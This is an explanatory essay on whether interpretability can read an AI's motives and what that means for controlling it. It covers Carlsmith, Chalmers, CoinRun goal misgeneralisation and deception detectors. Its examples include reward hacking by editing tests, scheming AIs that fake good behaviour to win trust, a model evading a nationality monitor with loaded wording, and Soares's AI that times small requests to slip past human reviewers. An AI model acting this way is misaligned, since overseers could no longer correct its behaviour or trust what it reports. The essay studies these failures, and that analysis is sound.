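# Reading an AI's Motives from Its Internals: What Cannot Yet Be Read and What That Means for Control

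## What it would mean to read an AI's motives

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT and the software agents that now write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each model is an artificial neural network, which converts text into numbers and performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on them to produce more text. The company that trains a model can inspect every number in it but still can't reliably tell from those numbers what the system is trying to achieve.

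Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what such networks do in terms a person can understand. People disagree about how much AI safety depends on it. On one view, nobody can reliably control an AI's motivations without being able to read them from its internals, because an AI that behaves well in tests may still have motivations that would make it behave badly elsewhere. The opposing view is that the reading tools are improving fast enough for developers to spot bad motivations early and step in. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, partly agrees with both views. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he traced many of the risks of AI to the opacity of the systems and gave his company the goal of tools that "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

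### Training a network, and looking inside it

A video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it, as Amodei points out, but nobody programs a language model's answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how training shapes them. Researchers don't know how to choose good values for the model's billions or trillions of parameters, so they start with random ones. They give the model a snippet of text to continue, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct next word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. In later rounds of training, developers score whole answers or tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well.

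In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the network's architecture, its data and the scoring, but not the procedures that the network ends up using.

A neural network's parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, so they are the same in every conversation. Its activations are the numbers it produces while processing a particular input, and they change with every word. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) estimates that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has over 10,000 activations for each word or word fragment at a single stage of processing.

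A developer can record all of this. Quanta Magazine compares it to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which is more than any neuroscientist has ever had, but says the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Anyone with the weights can run the network on a prompt and see what comes out, but it is hard to predict from the numbers what the network would do with prompts that nobody has tried.

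In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how to work out from that what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has that data about a human being. Chalmers observes that researchers do have it for neural networks, but lack a complete rule for translating it. One partial rule ties meaning to causes, so an internal pattern stands for cats if cats normally activate it. Another ties meaning to effects, so a pattern stands for cats if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Interpretability researchers routinely use both tests, though according to Chalmers, most theorists doubt that either could be a complete account of meaning.

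### Motivation as a way of ranking options

A system's motivations, as the term is used here, are the criteria by which it in effect ranks the options open to it. A system can have motivations in this sense without having feelings or a mind. Chalmers's simplest case is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

Suppose a user asks two coding models to fix a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. Both models write the same three lines of code, and the tests pass. But Model A ranks possible fixes by how well they do what the user asked, while Model B ranks them by whether the tests will pass, because its training rewarded passing tests. Model B is close to what Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls a classic reward-seeker, an AI that "wants high reward on the current episode", where an episode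 is one run through a training task.

Nobody could tell the two models apart by reading their code, but they behave differently when it is possible to meet one criterion without the other. For example, the real fix may be difficult and the test file editable, or the tests may check only one input, so that a hard-coded answer would pass. Model A keeps working on the function or reports that it is stuck. Model B edits the tests or hard-codes the answer. Researchers call Model B's behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The Alignment Forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment", depending on what motivated it.

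Real models are probably messier than A and B. A single model might rank options by the user's wishes in one setting and by test results in another, and then its motive could not be stated simply. Chalmers thinks that belief and desire may be crude categories for AI systems and that researchers may have to engineer better ones. The Alignment Forum post bases its account of motivation on which behaviour training favours, and acknowledges that this leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motivations. A correct reading taken at the end of training could therefore, in principle, go out of date.

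### Read access and write access

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names two abilities that developers would like to have. Read access to an AI's motivations means being able to learn them directly from its internals, without inferring them from its behaviour. Write access means being able to set them directly, by determining the criteria the AI uses to evaluate its options. A developer with read access could tell Model B from Model A before either encountered an editable test file, and one with write access could replace B's criterion with A's.

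Ordinary training changes the weights, and presumably the motivations too, but it doesn't count as write access because the developer rewards some behaviour and gets whatever motivation happens to produce it. In the example, that was B's motivation. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith lists the opacity of AI cognition among five difficulties that make it harder to predict how a system will act in situations too dangerous to test.

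Carlsmith assumes that write access requires read access, since it would be strange to write something one can't read. But a developer could have read access without write access, and discover that a model is scheming with no way to make it stop. Both kinds of access come in degrees, so a developer might be able to set the rough outline of an AI's motivations but none of the detail.

Carlsmith also admits that the line between reading a motivation and predicting behaviour well is hard to draw. A detector might fire reliably just before Model B edits a test file. In situations like the ones where researchers built it, the detector would work as well as a reading of the motive. Whether it would also fire before Model B gamed the score in a quite different way depends on what it picks up.

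People have very little of either kind of access to one another. As Carlsmith notes, there is no very useful lie detector that reads the brain directly, and what neuroscientists know about the brain's mechanics doesn't help much in predicting anyone's high-level motives. People judge one another's motives mostly from behaviour, with some help from introspection.

### Concepts, beliefs, plans and goals

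A tool that reads a network's internals might report any of four things, and it is easy to take one for another.

The least informative finding is that the network is representing a concept. While Model B works on the bug, some pattern in its activations might stand for "software test", which tells us the topic and little else. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, but the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

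A belief is a complete proposition that the system treats as true, such as "these tests don't cover empty lists". Chalmers prefers the word "model" for readers who are reluctant to attribute beliefs to machines. Finding a proposition in the system doesn't show that the system believes it, because a system can represent the same proposition in different roles. For example, it might represent a war as something that has broken out or as something to bring about.

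A plan is what the system is steering towards in the task at hand, such as changing a line of code and then running the tests. Researchers have already found short plans inside models. Amodei mentions work showing how a model writing poetry plans ahead for its rhymes. Chalmers would like to see a tool he calls a thought logger, which would list a system's beliefs and goals as they come and go. His sample log for a chess game lists the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself, which ends that goal.

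A lasting goal is whatever produces such plans from one task to the next. For Model B, it is the criterion that passing tests is what matters, which B would apply to a web page today and to a hospital's payroll software next month. Chalmers borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between attitudes that are active at a given moment and standing attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, active attitudes would sit in the activations and standing attitudes in the weights. If that is right, a lasting goal may leave little trace in the activations during a conversation where the goal isn't relevant.

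Most current tools detect concepts. Chalmers reviewed the main methods in early 2025 and found that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, suit concepts better than whole propositions. Probes, small classifiers trained on activations to detect one property, can sometimes detect something like a belief. He saw no obvious way to extend probes to goals, and no clear evidence in the published work that autoencoders captured goals. Newer tools turn activations into sentences, which can describe a goal, though the description may be wrong.

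Anthropic's researchers labelled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters. The feature might represent the idea of flattery, mark a habit of flattering, or be part of a goal of flattering people, and Chalmers thinks the results don't show which.

To control an AI system, a developer needs to know its lasting goal, because they have to predict what it will do when it gets options it has never had before. Knowing which concept or plan was active on one occasion isn't enough to predict that.

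### Checking a reading

Black-box methods for reading a model's motives use only its inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, is black-box evidence, even though it looks like a view of the inside. It is appealing because it is in ordinary language and may state goals outright. But as Chalmers notes, it is often unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what produced the answer. Evaluation awareness complicates both kinds of method. A model is evaluation-aware when it represents, in its writing or only in its activations, that someone is testing it. Such a model may act differently when it takes the situation to be real.

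To know whether a reading is right, researchers need ground truth, an independently known answer to compare it with. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black tiles. They could check the probes' readings against the board. Researchers have no such ground truth for the goals of a commercial language model, and the available kinds of evidence differ largely in how researchers deal with that lack.

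Theoretical arguments need no ground truth. They can show which motivations a given test would miss, but not how common those motivations are in the systems companies build. Reverse-engineering, which traces a network's computation piece by piece, can establish that a particular mechanism exists in a particular model. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether the current methods are sufficient for the failures that matter most to safety.

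Researchers can test a tool for reading motives on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour or goal. Because they know what the tool should find, they can measure its error rate over many trials. However, a planted motive may not resemble one that arose in ordinary training. Researchers can avoid this doubt by auditing a real system, which means investigating it for hidden or unintended goals, or by investigating real incidents, but they then have no known answer to check their findings against.

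Attempts to change a model's motives test write access, and they also test whether researchers read those motives correctly. If researchers suppress what they took to be Model B's test-passing goal and B keeps editing test files, they probably misread the goal. Forecasts are evidence only about timing, that is, whether the tools will be good enough before systems are powerful enough for mistakes to cause serious harm. In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, but he worried that even this might be too late.

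## The argument that control requires more than observed behaviour

Developers run their models through thousands of tests before release and watch what they do afterwards. The view that this can never be enough to control an AI's motivations rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The situations that matter most are those in which an AI could do catastrophic harm and get away with it, and nobody can safely test what it does in them.
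2. Good behaviour in the situations that people can test fits several motivations, and some of those would lead to bad behaviour in the situations that matter most.
3. Without read access to an AI's motivations, developers have to trust that its good behaviour will carry over from one set of situations to the other.
4. Developers don't have read access.

The conclusion is that developers have no assurance that they can control what the AI will do when it matters most. The first three premises concern what behaviour can reveal. The fourth describes today's tools, and better tools could make it false.

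### Four difficulties

Carlsmith divides the inputs an AI might receive into safe and dangerous ones. A dangerous input gives the AI a real chance of succeeding at what he calls rogue behaviour, such as escaping its developer's control or seizing power. If a developer tested a model on such an input and it went rogue, the developer might not get a second attempt. All training and testing therefore have to happen on safe inputs, and the resulting good behaviour has to extend to dangerous ones the first time, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

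He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first try that counted. An AI also only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. But three other difficulties make the step harder with AI than with Bob.

Training an AI on its observed behaviour can fail because the feedback is poor. Developers may be unable to judge what the AI is doing, for instance when it takes many complicated actions in a field they don't understand, and so may reward lies or cheating they failed to spot. It is unclear how much harm this does, since, as Carlsmith points out, a model that learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world. Developers may also notice a fault and still fail to train it away, as has happened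 with jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Some safe inputs are also impossible to use. Nobody can check how a model would behave in a world where someone had cured cancer, or train it on thousands of tasks that each take months. Safe inputs also become scarcer as models improve, because a model that is good enough at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options almost everywhere.

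The AI may also work against its developer. A scheming AI behaves well on safe inputs so that people will trust it with dangerous ones, as part of a plan to gain power. Researchers in very few sciences have to allow for a subject that may be trying to mislead them.

The remaining difficulty is opacity, the lack of read access. A developer with read access could look for scheming directly and would have to guess less. Carlsmith thinks poor feedback, adversarial behaviour and opacity matter mainly because they make behaviour on dangerous inputs harder to predict, so developers need to solve them only as far as that prediction requires.

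### What ten thousand tests can show

Suppose a developer thinks, from what they know of a model's training, that the odds are 9 to 1 that its motive is good. That is a probability of 90 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on those odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the motive is good ÷ chance of the evidence if the motive is bad)

The developer now runs 10,000 tests, and the model passes all of them. If a model with the bad motive is just as likely to pass each test as one with the good motive, the fraction is 1 each time, and multiplying by it leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

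Next, the developer takes one reading of the model's internals, using a tool that gives the all-clear to 90 per cent of models with the good motive and 10 per cent of models with the bad one. An all-clear is nine times likelier if the motive is good, so it moves the odds of a good motive from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The chance that the motive is bad falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. An alarm would have raised it to 50 per cent. This example assumes that the tool's error rates are known, but in practice someone would first have to measure them on models whose motives they already knew. A second all-clear from the same tool might also be much weaker evidence than the first, since the tool could repeat its mistake.

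A long clean test record is strong evidence against any motive that would occasionally show under test. If a model with the bad motive would slip up in one test out of every 1,000, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000, and a clean record would raise the odds that the model lacks the motive to roughly 200,000 to 1. If it would slip up only once in 10,000 tests, the same record would raise those odds to about 24 to 1. Model B, which ranks fixes by whether the tests will pass, would probably slip up if it were run many times with an editable test file.

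Behavioural tests would miss some bad motives because the tests never include the situation that triggers them. They would miss others because the model can tell, or suspects, that it is being tested. More varied tests help with missing triggers but don't help much against a model that recognises tests.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration that an AI can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

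The trained agent, a small neural network, completed such levels competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had kept its skill at the game but seemed to be pursuing "move right" rather than "get the coin". The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new setting.

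In every training level, the two goals had led to the same place and earned the same reward, so any number of similar levels would not have shown which goal the agent had learned. Scores can also hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a later study, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

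Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, which required keys that were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

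The CoinRun fault was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But in both cases the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate and could build levels to do it. A developer can't build equivalent training cases for dangerous inputs.

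One further experiment complicates the case for reading internals. The agent had two parts: an actor that chose its moves, and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They were highest just in front of the end wall, as if the goal were to reach it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had the same goal, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

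Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic, the part that looks most like a store of values, would have been wrong, and it took a behavioural test to show this. The experiment supports the premise that good behaviour fits several motives, but not the idea that examining internals is always the better method.

### Knowing every action but not the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching an agent in every possible situation would still not settle what its motives are, although CoinRun might suggest that it would. They were studying how a machine could work out what people want from their behaviour, but the proof applies to any agent.

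Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns those scores into a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows it perfectly, which leaves no situation untested. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it.

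Take a coding model that always fixes the function and never edits the tests. At least three pairs produce that policy:

| Planner | Score for fixing the function | Score for editing the tests | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | +1 | −1 | Fix the function |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | −1 | +1 | Fix the function |
| Indifferent: fixes the function whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Fix the function |

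The anti-rational planner chooses the action it scores lowest, but its scores are also reversed, so the two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, does not rule out the odd pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent pair is close to the simplest possible, because every pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and this one contains little else. The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, and they admit that one could design a language in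 which the result fails. They also argue, without proving it, that the correct account of a human being is more complicated than the odd ones, because it would have to include the exact size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Developers can make such assumptions about AI too. For example, it seems reasonable to assume that a model that writes good software isn't choosing the worst option by its own standards.

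The theorem matters less for control than it may appear to, because a developer who knew a model's whole policy would know what it would do on every dangerous input and wouldn't need to know why. The rational and the anti-rational model also rank their options identically in effect, so they have the same motivation in the sense used here. The difference between them would matter if something changed the planner but not the scores, or the scores but not the planner. For example, if further training repaired the anti-rational planner but left the scores alone, the model would start editing tests. This gives developers who keep retraining a system a reason to care about more than its current behaviour, but the more pressing problem is the one in CoinRun, where nobody has seen the whole policy.

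Interpreting internal evidence also requires assumptions. A researcher who finds something like a score inside a network still has to decide whether the system is seeking high scores or avoiding them.

### Trust between people

Carlsmith distinguishes between whether we can trust an AI as much as we would trust a human in the same position and whether we can trust it enough, whatever we think of humans. It may seem unfair to demand more of AI, since people give one another power without reading anybody's brain, but this objection treats these standards as the same.

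He suspects that the human standard may not be very hard for AIs of roughly human ability to meet. They will probably go through far more behavioural testing than any person does, even people in highly trusted posts, and developers can shape them far more actively. But he thinks the absolute standard is the one that matters, because the fact that a human would also be risky is little reassurance when deciding whether to offer someone the chance to take over the world.

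The comparison also hides where trust in people comes from. Bob has never faced the relevant test, so Carlsmith's confidence in him can't come from test results. Much of it presumably comes from what Carlsmith knows about human beings in general, through history and through being one. In terms of the odds example, Bob starts with very good prior odds. People judging an AI model have no such background knowledge to draw on, or at least much less of it.

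### A behavioural science of AI motivation

AI developers can run far more controlled experiments than psychologists, whose experiments on people are few, slow and expensive. A developer can put the same model through an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of how a model behaves on every safe input that people can test. Developers could press it whenever they did anything to the model, and use the results to build theories that predict how training affects behaviour. Other AI systems could do much of this work.

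He gives an example of how this might be enough. Suppose a model has access to a button that would give it more computing power and help with most of its tasks, but its developers want it never to press the button. They have trained it with many kinds of users, but never with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict how it will behave with Dolphins fans, they can also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test whether the model presses the button when it first meets them. If it doesn't, there is no particular reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

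This works because developers can study other steps similar to the one from Jets fans to Dolphins fans. They may have nothing similar to study for the step from having no real chance of taking power to having one. That step may have effects that no safe test reveals, as power sometimes does in people. Carlsmith also wants developers to avoid taking that step while making a model more capable. He compares doing both to giving a kind person an untested drug that raises intelligence and then an opportunity to rob you. Their behaviour would be harder to predict than if you gave them only the opportunity.

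The example also assumes that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Carlsmith's plan for safe motivations has four steps, and he puts this assumption into a step of its own:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there.
3. Learn enough about how AIs generalise to be justifiably confident about the dangerous inputs.
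4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

He considers the check for faking the hardest step, because a capable schemer behaves just as a safe AI would. Developers could stage a false opportunity to seize power and see whether the model takes it, but a model cleverer than they are might recognise the test and wait for a real opportunity. If they catch a model scheming and train it until their detector no longer flags it, they may only have taught it to hide its scheming better. Using the detector only as a final check, and never as a training signal, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

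Researchers could therefore learn a lot from studying the behaviour of models that can't or don't deceive their testers, but they also need some other kind of evidence for models that might.

### Training as a form of control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think the pessimists underrate ordinary training. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose makes what the essay calls the white box argument. Parents raise children with examples, rewards and punishments, without being able to observe or adjust their neurons, and most children turn out reasonably well. Developers, by contrast, can adjust every weight in a network, because the training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each one would most improve the score.

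Belrose considers gradient descent "almost impossible to trick", because everything the network computes, including any secret plan, enters into the calculation of each update. A plan to kill the developers does nothing to earn better ratings, and gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, so training would almost surely weaken the plan. As a biological precedent, Belrose points to the brain's reward system, which adjusts neural circuits directly and, despite using quite crude signals, reliably gives people empathy for their friends and an instinct to look after their children.

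The essay credits developers with "full read-write access" to a network, but that access is to its numbers, not its motivations. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to a later essay by Belrose and Pope, objects that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Belrose and Pope. In the discussion of Steven Byrnes's post *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose maintains that the argument holds wherever developers use this kind of direct optimisation. Developers can meet that condition without understanding the result.

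CoinRun is a better test of the argument. Gradient descent could adjust every weight in the agent, and the reward was correct in every level, but the agent still learned to move right. Training did not push against that goal, which was simple and did not reduce the reward. Belrose's argument works best against an elaborate plot that does not improve the model's performance. It is weaker against a simple wrong goal that scores as well as the right one, and against scheming, because a schemer's plan is its reason for performing well in training and so does earn reward.

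Belrose and Pope expect control to last as AI improves, since "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation". In a reply, Ryan Greenblatt accepts this if each generation can make sure the next is aligned in a strong sense. But Greenblatt argues that control may eventually fail if each generation can only keep the next from doing damage while getting useful work out of it. Greenblatt's counterexample is a world in which all AIs smarter than humans are deceptive, and turn on people once the AIs are doing work that people can hardly oversee.

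Byrnes raises the separate problem that a future AI that keeps learning after release may no longer be the system its developers experimented on. Belrose proposes including this learning in the experiments by letting the AI learn in different environments and observing what happens.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Control may also require less than the argument assumes. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will give AIs a messy set of alien drives and that a superintelligence with such drives would be fatal. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, finds it quite plausible that the drives will be alien but doubts that this has to be fatal.

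His reason is that developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, not one whose goals they would be happy to see it pursue without limit. He compares the AI they need to an image classifier. Image classifiers don't see as people do, and they can be fooled by carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. Similarly, an AI might refuse to seize power for reasons that no human would recognise, and that is enough if it refuses on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

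An AI with long-term aims will have some reason to seek power, since power helps with most aims. Whether it acts on that reason also depends on things such as how strongly it is disposed against the particular actions involved, how likely it is to fail and how much it would lose by failing. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to conclude that an AI with some ambition will attempt a takeover. He also objects that some people count an AI's strange behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count its good behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is easier than they feared.

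A developer reading a model's motives would therefore need good evidence about how the model would respond to a chance to go rogue, not a full inventory of its drives. But Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make this response harder to predict, because people have less idea of how such motives will apply to a new case. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power over people might work, but he calls it extremely dangerous.

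### No assurance and no control

The four premises are about what developers can know, and they don't determine what a model will do. Model A, which ranks fixes by how well they do what the user asked, will leave the test files alone whether or not anybody has verified its motive. A company that released it based on ordinary tests would have been right about the model without having good enough evidence.

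The conclusion that developers have no control also requires the premise that training usually produces motives that fail on dangerous inputs. CoinRun is evidence that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal in a small agent. How often this happens in large language models, and how often the wrong goal would be dangerous, are empirical questions that neither CoinRun nor the theorem can settle.

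The premises also don't establish that reading motives is the only way to get assurance. Developers can also restrict what a model can do, so that it meets fewer dangerous inputs. In the introduction to his series, Carlsmith describes this approach as most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He expects that companies will probably also need a mature science of motivation by the time they build superintelligence.

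The argument does support a more limited conclusion. If a model has real opportunities to do catastrophic harm and may be able to recognise a test, passing more tests of the same kind shouldn't make anyone much more confident in it. Their initial confidence depends largely on what they believe about training, which Belrose and the pessimists disagree about. Suppose an optimist puts the odds of a good motive at 99 to 1 and a pessimist puts them at 1 to 9. If the model passes 10,000 tests that it would pass with either a good or a bad motive, neither has any reason to change their odds. An internal reading nine times as likely under a good motive as under a bad one would take the optimist to 891 to 1 and the pessimist to even odds.

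## Why full access to a network does not reveal its goals

Immature tools may be the only reason developers can't yet read an AI's goals. But philosophers and AI researchers have described obstacles that better tools might not remove. If they are right, developers may never be able to read an AI's goals more than partially.

### Nothing to check a goal against

Researchers who read the positions of Othello tiles from a network could check their readings against the board. They have no equivalent way to check a reading of a network's goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain this problem in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can often work out the third. Biologists can infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they already have a good idea of what it wants: to feed, flee,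 fight or mate. Researchers studying a language model can see its actions but have to guess at both its beliefs and its desires.

A model's beliefs also shift with context. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told the company's Gemini model in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to talk it out of this. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the original instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false statements weren't lies, and a researcher who labelled them as lies would be testing a lie detector against incorrect labels.

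A chatbot also does little except talk. People's actions sometimes reveal a belief that their words deny, but when a chatbot contradicts itself in two conversations, it isn't obvious which statement it believes.

Smith and colleagues don't think this makes the task hopeless. They hold that a system has a belief or goal to the extent that assuming it has one helps people predict what it will do. Researchers can test this assumption by changing one detail of a situation at a time, which is roughly how biologists study deception in primates and ravens. Software agents are better subjects than chatbots because they also edit files and run commands, and these actions may contradict what they say.

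This reply works where researchers can stage the relevant situation. For example, they can check a reading of Model B, the coding model whose only goal is passing tests, by giving it a test file it can edit. But they can't stage a real chance to seize power, so they would have to rely on the tool's record in cases they could check and on an argument that the dangerous case is similar enough.

### Proving that a motive is absent

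A developer who searches a model for signs of a plan to deceive people and finds none may have missed it. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, points out that interpretability can provide evidence that a mechanism exists, but that it is very hard to prove that none does. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of the model would be enough to rule out such a plan, or 99 per cent, or 99.99. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part.

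One possible answer is to run only the part of a network that people understand. If researchers could explain 99.9 per cent of its computation, they could build a version from the explained parts and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Current explanations fall far short of that. The rebuilt version could also carry over unexplained behaviour, because the explanations of its parts might be only roughly right.

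In practice, developers can do without proof, but they need to know how often their search misses a bad motive. If a tool misses one bad model in five, an all-clear can multiply the odds of a good motive by five at most, however few false alarms the tool raises. Odds of 9 to 1 would rise to 45 to 1 at most. Suppose a better tool finds the bad motive in all 100 models on which researchers test it. A tool that misses 3 per cent of bad motives would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, so the test is reasonable evidence for a miss rate below about 3 per cent, but not for a rate of zero. With a 3 per cent miss rate and no false alarms, an all-clear would multiply the odds by about 33. That is useful evidence, but the figure holds only for motives like those in the test.

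### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Philosophers call believing, wanting, intending and supposing *propositional attitudes* because each is a stance towards a complete proposition. Chalmers points out that finding concepts such as *kill* and *humans* in a network does not reveal an attitude unless we also know how the network combines them into a proposition and which attitude it has towards that proposition.

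Researchers have made some progress on detecting how networks combine concepts. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, they trained one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries, and a third to detect which name the network had tied to which country. From the three probes together, they could read that Greg lives in Italy. In another experiment, researchers found a middle layer that seemed crucial to a language model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it to change the location to Rome. The model's advice to people who wanted to see the tower was then to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete the sentence "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had changed something narrower than what we would normally call a belief.

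Stances are harder to read, because training a probe for goals requires examples of things a model is known to want, and researchers have none.

Chalmers's proposed thought logger would have to solve both problems, using facts about a network's computation and relevant facts about its surroundings. He would like it to record the system's attitudes, which earlier attitudes led to each new one, and which internal mechanisms were responsible. The log could never be complete, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to active or important attitudes, or letting people search it. A developer worried about takeover could search it, since they mainly need answers to a few questions.

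Chalmers argues that a complete theory of what gives internal states their content, together with full data about a network, should be enough to work out the network's attitudes. Nobody has such a theory. He thinks a partial one, covering certain systems or certain attitudes, is a realistic aim, but he expects the whole programme to take decades.

### Deception without a deception component

A scheming AI has to deceive people, so a deception detector might serve much the same purpose as a tool that reads the AI's goals. But the detector's builders first have to decide what counts as deception. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. They contrast it with simpler kinds found in nature. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player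 deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe.

AI examples can be hard to place on this scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues suspect it picked up a habit with no awareness of the purpose. Habits and plans of this kind may have nothing in common internally, so a detector that finds the habit might not find the plan.

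Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model means to deceive. MASK, a published honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions describing the agent's rigid posture. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write instructions like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. If it took the scene to be fiction, it wasn't trying to mislead anybody.

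Nate Soares argues in "Deep Deceptiveness" that good examples of deception wouldn't be enough either. He imagines an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought leading towards deception. Long instructions cause delays because people review them, and the AI notices the delays. It can't think about avoiding review, so it gets stuck and translates the problem into a more abstract form, as it has learned to do with any hard problem. The abstract version is a network of points and connections, some of which represent the reviewers and how carefully each one checks. A routine search finds that the best solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. The AI has found a way around its reviewers without having a thought that its training would have blocked.

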